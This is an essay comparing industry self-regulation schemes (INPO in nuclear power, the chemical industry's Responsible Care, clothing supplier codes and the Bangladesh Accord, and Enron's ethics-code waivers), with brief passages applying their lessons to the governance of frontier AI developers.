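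After the hole at Davis-Besse was discovered, INPO blamed senior management. In a confidential report, it warned other utilities that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that this attitude might be widespread. The public learned of the warning because someone leaked the report to the *New York Times* (Schaefer 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*).

INPO's other weakness is that it depends on the regulator, which has come to depend on it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer NRC inspections. But utilities listened to INPO partly because the NRC might otherwise act against them, as it did at Peach Bottom, so INPO may become weaker if the NRC relies on it and does less itself.

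New companies are already hesitating to join. In April 2026 only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for new reactors took part in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

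### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

The chemical industry also wrote a code after a disaster. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

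On paper, Responsible Care reached the top, because each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. But King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that no outsider had to verify those assessments and that the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating an amount. King and Lenox noted that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

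King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions, to collect records for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and line of business, and scored each facility on how far it was above or below that estimate.

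Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Members may have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully.

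Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier firms join. They needed something that made a company more likely to join but had no effect of its own on pollution at the plant they were measuring. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gave the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow keener to join, but it wouldn't directly make Dow cut pollution in Louisiana. The method fails if a cleaner process at one plant makes it cheaper to clean up the others.

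A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of progress. The earlier working paper, with a smaller sample, also found no reduction on average, but it found increases, of 7% to 9%, in only a few versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain.

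The results for accidents differ from those for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller drop, 0.66 per 100 plants. One possible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion does great damage to the company itself, while legal emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A code that spreads good practice may be enough where companies already want the result.

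The industry responded to King and Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would have outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory for the whole programme. Two studies tested the effect of certification using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible change in emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents across 1,136 facilities.

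These findings count against the common view, which King and Lenox shared, that Responsible Care mainly lacked informed outsiders. Estimates from a few hundred plants could miss a small benefit, and the accident record may have had less room to improve. But certifiers who check that a company has the right procedures can pass one whose emissions haven't fallen. INPO's inspectors watch people work and report what they find to the chief executive and, if necessary, go past him.

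### What another industry could copy

Any trade association could use some of INPO's methods. It could inspect head offices as well as factories, send inspectors from rival firms, show chief executives each other's results and promise to write to the board when management ignores a warning. The heater makers' association could adopt all of these at its next meeting, but it would be harder to make Joan Oakes care.

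The chemical industry also believed that one company's disaster hurt everyone, and chief executives sat on its association's board, so these factors don't explain the difference. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, pointed to three other conditions. The nuclear industry had fewer companies. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility could let another utility's engineers into its plant without losing customers. And the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", able to punish a company that ignored its peers. By King and Lenox's count, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC.

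A fourth condition is that running a plant well is profitable. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO was therefore often asking chief executives for something that would also make them money.

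The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered proposing a body like INPO for offshore drilling. William Reilly, its co-chair, said such a body would have to come in addition to strong federal regulation.

### INPO as a model for artificial intelligence

Researchers have looked to INPO for lessons about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on the nuclear and aviation industries to argue that industry-led safety bodies can reduce the risks from these models without overburdening developers. Its examples of existing AI consortia include the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up.

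A writer for the legal website Lawfare objects that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and that voluntary membership leaves it with no means of enforcement. Every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Forum, but xAI's absence matters because every operator belonged to INPO.

In July 2026 the leading American proposals took FINRA as their model instead of INPO. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body modeled on FINRA. According to Lawfare, the White House was also reviewing a proposal, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. FINRA's design deals with firms that refuse to join, but it doesn't automatically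 provide what INPO did at Peach Bottom, where inspectors judged the company's management and presented their conclusions to its directors.

AI developers lack several other conditions that INPO had. They compete fiercely for customers and staff, so each has reason to keep a rival's engineers out. The Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Such intervention is much less predictable than regulation by an agency that has inspectors and can close plants, so executives can't easily tell what would happen if they ignored an industry body.

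Pate's letter could matter because Philadelphia Electric's directors could replace Everett, who had no controlling stake. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who would receive such a letter.

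## Clothing brands and their suppliers: codes for factories and not for buyers

INPO's inspectors visited utilities' head offices as well as their power plants. Clothing brands also pay for inspections, but only of factories that other companies own. Most large brands design and sell clothes and leave the sewing to suppliers, many of them in Asia. Since the early 1990s brands have required these suppliers to follow labour codes on wages, hours and safety. A brand adopts its code voluntarily, but a factory that wants the brand's orders has little choice. The codes usually don't cover the brand's own decisions about the prices it pays suppliers, its deadlines and changes to orders after production has started.

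### Nike's code and Nike's audits

Levi Strauss, the jeans maker, introduced a supplier code in 1991, and Nike followed in 1992. By the mid-2000s Nike had about 24,000 employees of its own, while more than 600,000 people made its products in over 800 factories. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) recounts that Nike's managers at first refused any responsibility for its suppliers' workers because Nike didn't employ them.

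Nearly every specific rule in the 2005 version of Nike's code has "the contractor" as its subject. The contractor must pay at least the legal minimum wage, must not use forced labour, and must not regularly require more than 60 hours of work a week. In the preamble, Nike described itself as a company that does what people expect of a leader, but it made no promise about prices or deadlines.

Nike enforced the code with 90 compliance staff. Their most thorough audit covered more than 80 items and took about 48 hours, and Nike announced it to factories in advance. Local compliance managers also graded every supplier from A to D, partly to help Nike decide where to place orders. Nike gave the results to Locke and colleagues, which let them check whether factories improved.

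The 575 factories that had been through the full audit scored 65% on average, with individual scores from about 20% to 90%. Of the 763 factories Nike had graded more than once, 42% kept the same grade, 36% got a worse one and 22% improved. Some of the decline may reflect stricter grading, because Nike was demanding more of suppliers in those years. By contrast, the 117 factories that went through a second full audit raised their average from 64% to 70%. But Nike's compliance managers suspected that factories were learning to pass by tidying their paperwork and perhaps coaching their workers.

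Factories scored better if Nike's staff visited them more often, even when Locke and colleagues left out visits by compliance staff. They suggested that Nike's production specialists were helping factories to plan their work, which reduced the need for overtime. But Nike may simply have sent those specialists to better factories. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) is a stronger test because it compares changes over time in more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers as some adopted lean manufacturing, a method for cutting waste and delay. Adoption reduced breaches, mainly on pay and hours, by 15 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on health and safety.

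### How an order can break the code

Padma Shirts, an invented factory, has 100 workers. It agrees to make 19,200 shirts for a European brand at $5.00 each. A shirt takes an hour of work, so the order will take four weeks at 48 hours a week. The brand's code allows no more than 60 hours a week. Fabric and other costs come to $4.20 a shirt and wages to 40 cents, which leaves the factory a profit of 40 cents a shirt.

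Just before sewing starts, the brand changes the collar. The new fabric takes a week to arrive, but the price and the delivery date stay the same. The 100 workers now have three weeks to do 19,200 hours of work, or 64 hours a week each. If they stop at 60 hours a week, the factory will be 1,200 shirts short.

Padma's manager could make up the lost week by sending the shirts by air, but that costs 60 cents more per shirt than by sea, and she makes only 40 cents a shirt. Keeping to 48-hour weeks would take 34 more trained workers, with machines, for three weeks. A nearby workshop could sew the missing 1,200 shirts, but the code forbids subcontracting without permission. If she refused the new collar, she would probably lose the next order. Overtime at double pay adds only 10 cents a shirt, so she orders 64-hour weeks and hopes the auditors don't see the real timesheets.

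If auditors see the long hours, the factory will lose marks. On Nike's scale, working weeks of 60 to 72 hours were enough for a C. The audit has no place to record the change of collar. The brand could have prevented the breach by waiting another week or paying for the flight, but its code did not require either.

### Evidence from suppliers

In 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, surveyed suppliers about their customers. *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains* (Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro) reports that 1,454 of 41,387 suppliers replied, from 87 countries and many industries. The response rate was poor, at under 4%, and suppliers with a grievance may have been keener to answer. But the worst factories were probably never contacted, because the mailing list came mainly from an ethical-trade database.

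Of the suppliers who replied, 93% had customers who expected them to follow a code, and about half of this group got no help in meeting it. In the previous year, 39% had accepted orders priced below the cost of production, as had 52% of those in textiles and clothing. They usually did so to secure future orders. When asked about deadlines that were too short, 59% said their workers did more overtime.

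Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro used the survey to roughly estimate the size of these effects, comparing suppliers of similar size, industry and national level of development. Suppliers whose buyers imposed prices below cost paid hourly wages about 11% lower. Those with too little time for more than half of their orders had working weeks 2.7% longer, which adds less than two hours to a 60-hour week. Weekly averages can hide bad weeks like Padma's, but judging by these estimates, short deadlines are only one of several causes of excessive hours.

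More detailed evidence comes from Bangladesh, the largest clothing exporter after China. *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* (Anner, 2019) reports a survey of 223 factories there in 2016 and 2017. On average, the price buyers paid for a garment fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016, and the time they allowed for an order fell from 93 days to 86. Only 19% of factories said buyers did not change specifications after production started. In December 2013 the government raised the minimum wage by 77%, and 87% of factories said their buyers did not pay more afterwards. In a separate survey of 188 workers, the average working week was 63 hours, and 77% said overtime was compulsory.

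Factory owners have an interest in blaming their customers. The 2011 starting point is also a problem, because cotton was unusually expensive that year and some of the later fall in prices must reflect cheaper fabric. But Anner points out that cotton rose by 22% between 2015 and 2017 while the price of Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 10%, which makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to cotton. Showing that low prices caused the long hours is harder, because Anner had no comparison group of factories whose buyers paid more.

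Low prices are also a weaker explanation of unsafe buildings than of overtime. *Purchasing practices and factory level noncompliances* (2023), a review of the research, found the most evidence that buyers' practices affect hours, contracts and pay, and only some evidence that they affect safety. Anner argues that when orders are unpredictable, owners choose cheap and dangerous premises to save on rent, which is a fixed cost. This is plausible, but he also reports that 451 workers died in Bangladeshi garment factory disasters between 1990 and 2005. Much of that period came before the squeeze on prices, when factories had very high profit margins, so some owners did not provide safe buildings even when they could afford them.

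### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified the factory under SA8000, a private labour standard that covers fire safety. That November, a fire at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh killed 112 people.

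On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before. The bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside. Auditors had checked at least two of the factories against a code used by European retailers, but their audits did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

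The auditors at Ali Enterprises were supposed to check the exits, and they passed the factory. At Rana Plaza, nobody had asked the auditors to check whether the building was structurally sound. A stricter audit could have helped in both cases, but brands or factories usually pay the auditors, who hope for repeat business. Auditors of AI companies can have the same conflict of interest. Even after a stricter audit, someone would still have had to pay for a fire door or a new column.

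### A contract that bound the brands

Unions and campaigners had written a binding agreement on factory safety before either disaster. Gap helped with the text, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, but announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its suppliers itself. Few brands signed before Rana Plaza, but dozens did within weeks of it. Alford (2013) listed H&M, Marks & Spencer and Tesco among the early signatories in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* and noted that Walmart and Gap had not signed.

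The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. It put duties on the brands as well as on their suppliers. Each brand had to make its factories accept inspections and repairs, and to drop any supplier that persistently refused. Each brand also had to help pay for the programme in proportion to the clothes it bought, up to $500,000 a year. The chief inspector was independent of the companies, unions and factories, and had to publish a report on each factory within six weeks.

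The clause on money came closest to covering the decisions that supplier codes had left out. Brands had to negotiate terms that made it "financially feasible" for factories to stay safe and make repairs, though they could do this through loans or other help instead of higher prices. Each brand negotiated separately. An agreement among rivals on what to pay would probably have conflicted with competition law.

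| Decision | Typical supplier code | 2013 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Building and fire safety | Binds the factory | Binds the factory through its buyers, with public inspection reports |
| Price | Not covered | Must make safety affordable, or the brand must help in another way |
| Size of orders | Not covered | Main factories keep their volume for two years, if commercially viable |
| Deadlines and late changes | Not covered | Not covered |
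| Wages and hours | Binds the factory | Mostly outside the agreement |
| Breach by a brand | No formal remedy | Committee ruling, then binding arbitration |

Padma's manager would therefore have gained help with a fire door but none with the collar.

Under the Accord, a union or a brand first took a complaint to a committee of three union members, three company members and a neutral chair from the ILO. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, so the brands could not block a ruling on their own. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, who are private judges the parties help to choose. The arbitrators' decision was final, and either side could ask a court in the losing company's home country to enforce it.

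Boston Global Forum's case study *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)* points out that the agreement set no penalties. The agreement also did not specify where arbitrations would take place or which institution would run them. Alford welcomed the deal but criticised the drafting of its arbitration clause.

Even so, the Accord is good evidence of why most codes don't bind the companies that write them. Gap was free to reject a binding text in 2012, when the main pressure came from unions and campaigners. Six months later, more than a thousand deaths had made refusing harder, and dozens of companies accepted a similar text. Their lawyers evidently believed that a company could bind its own purchasing decisions, and most of these brands had not wanted to do so before.

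### The two claims against brands

IndustriALL and UNI brought two claims against two global fashion brands in July and October 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) gives the history. The court, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered the cases for a tribunal of three arbitrators. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims. It also ordered that the brands' names stay secret, and the names are blacked out in the published documents.

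The unions argued that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time and, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, had not ensured that factories could afford the work. Both brands settled before a hearing on these points, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before its hearing. The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 a factory, plus $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had done what they promised.

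No brand is known to have paid that much for breaking its own supplier code, and IndustriALL called the second settlement one of the largest of its kind. A supplier code gives nobody outside the company a right to bring such a claim. But arbitration had limits. The unions relied on free representation from the law firm Covington & Burling. Secrecy protected the two brands from customers and investors who might have punished them further. Because both cases settled, the arbitrators never said how much a brand must pay to make safety financially feasible, so other signatories learned little about what the clause required of them.

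### Repairs, and the brands that chose another scheme

Gap had said it would sign the Accord if the signatories changed how the Accord settled disputes. Instead, Gap, Walmart and other North American companies launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published the results and could cut off suppliers. But unions were not parties to the agreement and could not take a member to arbitration over the prices it paid suppliers or its failure to get factories repaired.

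By April 2019, Anner reports, the Accord's inspectors had recorded about 142,000 structural, fire and electrical violations at nearly 1,700 factories, and the programme had dealt with about 100,000 safety issues. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) credits the agreement's legal force with dramatic gains in building safety but notes long delays in finishing the work.

The Alliance's record complicates that explanation. When it closed at the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, a rate close to the Accord's. Its members faced the same public scrutiny, and some factories supplied brands in both schemes, so the Accord's inspectors and buyers may have brought about some of those repairs. Still, the comparison suggests that thorough inspections, published results and a credible threat to withdraw orders can get many buildings repaired even if nobody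 can sue the buyer. The right to sue mattered most where a brand failed to press its suppliers or left them without money, the issues in the two claims.

Neither scheme could easily reach factories that buyers didn't know they were using. About a third of Bangladeshi factories worked as informal subcontractors in 2015, according to *Beyond Bangladesh*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Accord applied to every supplier that made a signatory's goods, but its inspectors could visit only the factories on its list.

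### The Accord in 2026

The signatories replaced the original agreement in 2018 and again in 2021, when it became the International Accord. The 2021 version kept arbitration and the duty to pay prices that support safe workplaces, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord*. The RMG Sustainability Council, a local body, has run inspections in Bangladesh since June 2020. Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions, so they now help to govern the body that inspects their factories.

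In September 2026 the International Accord announced its 300th signatory, its most ever. These companies buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reports that inspectors in Bangladesh had recorded almost 294,000 safety problems by the end of August, and that the average factory had completed 81% of its repairs. After a gas cylinder explosion and fire at a factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, on 20 September, the Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had hazards to fix. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

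Pakistan's own programme began in January 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Brands sign up to it separately, so a company can belong to the International Accord and still leave out its Pakistani suppliers. Hugo Boss did this in 2026, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026). The Polish group LPP, which had clothes made at Rana Plaza, didn't renew either. Campaigners said inspectors had found lockable gates on escape routes at suppliers to both companies.

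Wages remain outside the agreement. In November 2026 Bangladeshi garment workers demonstrated for a higher minimum wage, and some clashed with the police. On 24 November, according to AFP's *Bangladesh : les syndicats du textile rejettent l'offre d'augmentation des patrons* (2026), their representatives were asking for 22,000 taka a month, about €160, and factory owners were offering 15,700. The government had brought workers and owners together in a committee to settle the figure. The committee did not include the foreign brands, although the prices they pay will largely decide whether factories can afford the new wage.

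## Enron's code of ethics and the board that set it aside

Clothing brands left their own buyers out of their codes, but the code of ethics at Enron, an energy company in Houston, covered its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and barred him from running partnerships that traded with the company. Between June 1999 and October 2000, Enron's chief executive and board approved three exceptions to the code for him. Fastow used two of them to run such partnerships, which made him tens of millions of dollars while he was still in charge of Enron's finances. Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

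Two inquiries reconstructed the story within months. The board commissioned the first, *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which traced the deals although Fastow declined to answer most of the investigators' questions. Because Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, the passages that judge the directors are the views of William Powers and Raymond Troubh alone. The second, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 past and present directors.

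### The rule and its exception

Enron's code barred full-time officers and employees from owning part of, or sharing in the profits of, any business that dealt with Enron. The same sentence let an officer hold such an interest if he disclosed it in writing to the chairman and chief executive, and if the chief executive decided that it did not harm "the best interests of the Company". Kenneth Lay held both posts, so he could grant an exception alone.

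Read literally, the clause also let Lay judge his own outside interests. It did not mention outside directors. One of them, Robert Belfer, received a mailed invitation to invest in Fastow's second partnership, and he told the Senate subcommittee that he threw it away unread. Powers and colleagues found no sign that any director had a financial interest in the partnerships.

### Three approvals

The first partnership, LJM1, was meant to protect Enron against a fall in the value of its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for the stake in 1998, and by May 1999 it was worth about $300 million. Enron had already counted the increase as profit, so it would have to report a loss if the price fell, and a contract barred it from selling until the end of the year. Fastow proposed a partnership that would hedge the shares by paying Enron if their price dropped.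 He would manage the partnership and find outside investors, but most of its capital would be Enron stock.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, disliked the idea. In an email of 28 May, Benjamin Neuhausen, one of its accounting specialists, asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of Enron's audit, agreed. He added that Fastow had accepted the condition that the chief executive and the board approve the venture before Andersen did. The code did not require a board vote, and the Senate subcommittee thought Andersen might have suggested holding one.

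Fastow took the plan to Lay and to Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, on 18 June. The directors received the papers by fax a week later, and on 28 June they met by telephone. In one hour they considered the partnership along with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The finance committee would usually have examined the plan first, but it had not. The board ratified the finding that Fastow's role would not harm Enron, and the deal closed on 30 June, the last day of the financial quarter. Fastow had told the directors that an outside accounting firm would give an opinion on whether the terms were fair, which the firm delivered in August.

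LJM2 was larger and more open-ended. Fastow wanted at least $200 million from institutions so that he could buy assets whenever Enron's business units wanted to sell them. The finance committee discussed the plan for 90 minutes on 11 October 1999, and the full board had approved it by the next day. On 13 October the investment bank Merrill Lynch released the sales document, which Fastow must have prepared before the vote. It advertised his access to Enron's information as a reason to invest. It also named two of his subordinates, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, as managers, although neither had the permission the code required. No director remembered asking to see the document.

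The board approved a third partnership, LJM3, in October 2000 after even less debate, but nobody ever set it up.

Kopper broke the code by secretly holding an interest in the partnerships, and he certified in writing as late as September 2000 that he was complying with it. Fastow's management of the partnerships was not a breach, because Lay and the board had set the code aside using a power it gave the chief executive. Someone reading the code's scope clause would have missed this gap in coverage. AI developers keep a similar power to override or amend their own safety policies. Separately, the Senate subcommittee concluded that the directors had not met their wider legal duties to shareholders.

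### What the partnerships did

Enron made more than 20 deals with LJM1 and LJM2. Much of their appeal came from the accounting rules of the time. A company could leave a partnership's debts off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the partnership and contributed at least 3% of the partnership's assets, with that money at risk throughout. Enron could therefore sell a poorly performing asset to LJM2, report a gain and less debt, and in some cases buy the asset back later. In May 2000 the finance committee heard that LJM2 had added more than $200 million to Enron's earnings in its first months.

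The largest hedging deals, known as the Raptors, were supposed to protect Enron from losses on its investments, but the vehicles that promised to pay Enron relied on Enron's own shares for their value. Powers and colleagues called these deals "transfers of economic risk from one Enron pocket to another" and estimated that the deals had overstated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

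Fastow did much better from the partnerships than Enron did. In October 2001 he told two directors that he had made $45 million from them on an investment of $5 million. Two other Enron employees, whom he had let into a related venture, each put in $5,800 and received $1 million.

### The safeguards

The board placed no controls on LJM1, which it regarded as a single deal on fixed terms. It placed several controls on LJM2 and added more a year later.

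| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer approve every deal | Some deals never reached them, and neither man checked whether deals were fair to Enron overall |
| Nobody who negotiates for Enron reports to Fastow | In at least 13 deals the negotiators did report to him |
| Skilling also approves every deal | He said he had no such duty, and his signature is missing from many approval forms |
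| The audit committee reviews the deals every year | It held two reviews of 15 to 30 minutes, using lists of one or two pages |
| The finance committee reviews the deals every quarter | It held one review, using the same list |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's income from the partnerships | It did no review before the newspapers reported on the partnerships |

Fastow's authority inside Enron undermined the controls that depended on his colleagues. In mid-2000 Enron's broadband business was selling LJM2 unused fibre-optic cable. Fastow didn't like the terms and complained directly to two of Enron's negotiators, who had to choose between getting Enron a good price and pleasing its finance chief. Their managers raised LJM2's maximum return from 18% to 25% if the cable took more than two years to resell. The cable sold within two years, and the broadband staff still thought they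 had made a good deal.

Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, reported to Fastow and had to negotiate against him. In March 2000 he took the problem to Skilling. McMahon wrote in his notes for the meeting that he felt pressure to make a deal he didn't think was in Enron's interest, but Skilling remembered only a conversation about McMahon's pay. Soon afterwards McMahon accepted a different job at Enron. Neither man told Lay or the board.

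The approval form for each deal came with the boxes already ticked. One question was whether any outsider had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and Enron could truthfully answer "no" if it had never asked anyone.

Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, tried to find out what Fastow was earning. He asked Enron's senior pay officer for the outside income of all the top executives, without naming Fastow because he didn't want to start gossip. He asked twice, got nothing and let the matter drop. A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million from the partnerships. LeMaistre and another director then telephoned Fastow, who told them he had made $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. The board put Fastow on leave the next day, so it evidently could act against him once it knew the amount.

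Better execution of the controls might not have been enough. Powers and Troubh pointed out that most of them were meant to ensure Enron got a fair price. In several deals it was unclear that Enron was really selling anything, so a check on the price couldn't detect the problem. They also thought the number of controls should have warned the directors, and that the board should never have approved a conflict of interest that needed so many.

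### The directors' defence

According to the transcript in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Hearing 107-511*, Winokur disputed press accounts and told senators that the board had "applied" the code rather than waived it. He said the code allowed an officer's outside interest if the chief executive made the necessary finding. This is a reasonable reading of the code, but the papers for all three partnerships used the word "waiver" in asking for the directors' approval. Winokur also described the test as whether an investment "presents no probability of any conflict of interest". Fastow's plan could hardly have met that test, as the directors were adding controls to deal with his conflict of interest.

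The directors also argued that LJM2 gave Enron an extra buyer, which might move faster and more cheaply than a stranger, and that Enron didn't have to sell to it. Powers and Troubh accepted that this was a legitimate advantage and that the controls were a genuine effort to protect Enron.

The directors' main defense was that others had deceived them. John Duncan, the longest-serving director, said that a board overseeing more than 20,000 employees had to rely on what its officers reported, and that management and the auditors had hidden what they knew. There is good evidence for this. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected a return of about 18% on its investments. In October he showed LJM2's own investors a projection of 51%. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest while deciding whether to keep Enron as a client. Two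 of them met the audit committee a week later, but none of the committee members whom Powers and colleagues interviewed could recall hearing about these concerns.

The Senate subcommittee replied that the directors had known enough to ask questions. Fastow had said he spent three hours a week on the partnerships, yet directors were told in the same briefing that LJM2 had produced more than $2 billion of cash flow for Enron, and none asked how he had managed it. Three expert witnesses could not think of another listed company that had allowed such an arrangement. One, Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, said he would have voted against it and resigned the next day if he had lost. The subcommittee also thought financial ties had made the directors less independent. Enron and Lay, for example, had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a cancer centre that LeMaistre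 used to run. A lawyer for the board called the report "very unfair", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*.

Fastow had told the directors openly that he would run a business that traded with Enron, so deception is a poor explanation for their approvals, though it does explain why they didn't know how much he was making. Most of the directors the subcommittee interviewed still defended the decision and said they would support a similar plan at another company if it had the right controls.

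### Congress chooses disclosure

The subcommittee recommended that boards prohibit companies from doing business with firms that their senior staff owned or ran. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that summer, took a milder approach to ethics codes. Section 406 created the duty that Brindle would face as a public company, to disclose whether it had an ethics code and, if not, explain why, but the section covered only codes for senior financial officers. Companies also had to disclose immediately any change to that code or waiver from it.

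The statute would have covered Fastow but not Lay. The SEC extended its detailed rules to chief executives in January 2003, reasoning that a chief executive should meet at least the same standards as the finance staff who work for her. The rules define a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. They also cover implicit waivers, which occur when an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company does nothing about it within a reasonable time. The company must report a waiver to the SEC within five business days, giving the executive's name and the date, or post this information on its website if it has announced in advance that it will do so. Companies outside the United States can wait until their annual report.

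The rules do not require companies to have a code, and they leave the contents and penalties largely to each company. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange go further. They now require listed companies to adopt a code that binds their directors and to disclose waivers for their leaders, as FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley* explains.

The New York Stock Exchange lets only the board or one of its committees grant such waivers. That rule would not have stopped Fastow, since Enron's board voted for all three partnerships. Disclosure might have embarrassed the directors, but Winokur's argument suggests how a company could avoid it. If a code permits any outside interest that the chief executive approves, the company can say that an approved interest complies with the code and that it has no waiver to report.

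### What companies disclosed

Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested the waiver rule by comparing it with an older one. Under the older rule, companies must describe significant deals with their own executives in the proxy statement sent to shareholders each year, whether or not their codes allow such deals. The researchers checked these statements for deals that the companies' codes seemed to forbid, then looked for matching waivers. They found one waiver and 33 apparent breaches without one, which means that companies disclosed only about one in 34 of the waivers they should have.

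The true rate could be lower, because the method misses any deal that a company also left out of its proxy statement. It could also be somewhat higher, since the researchers had to judge from outside whether a deal broke a company's code. An earlier abstract based on less data, which Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010) quotes, reported a similar result, with one waiver in four years and 30 apparent breaches.

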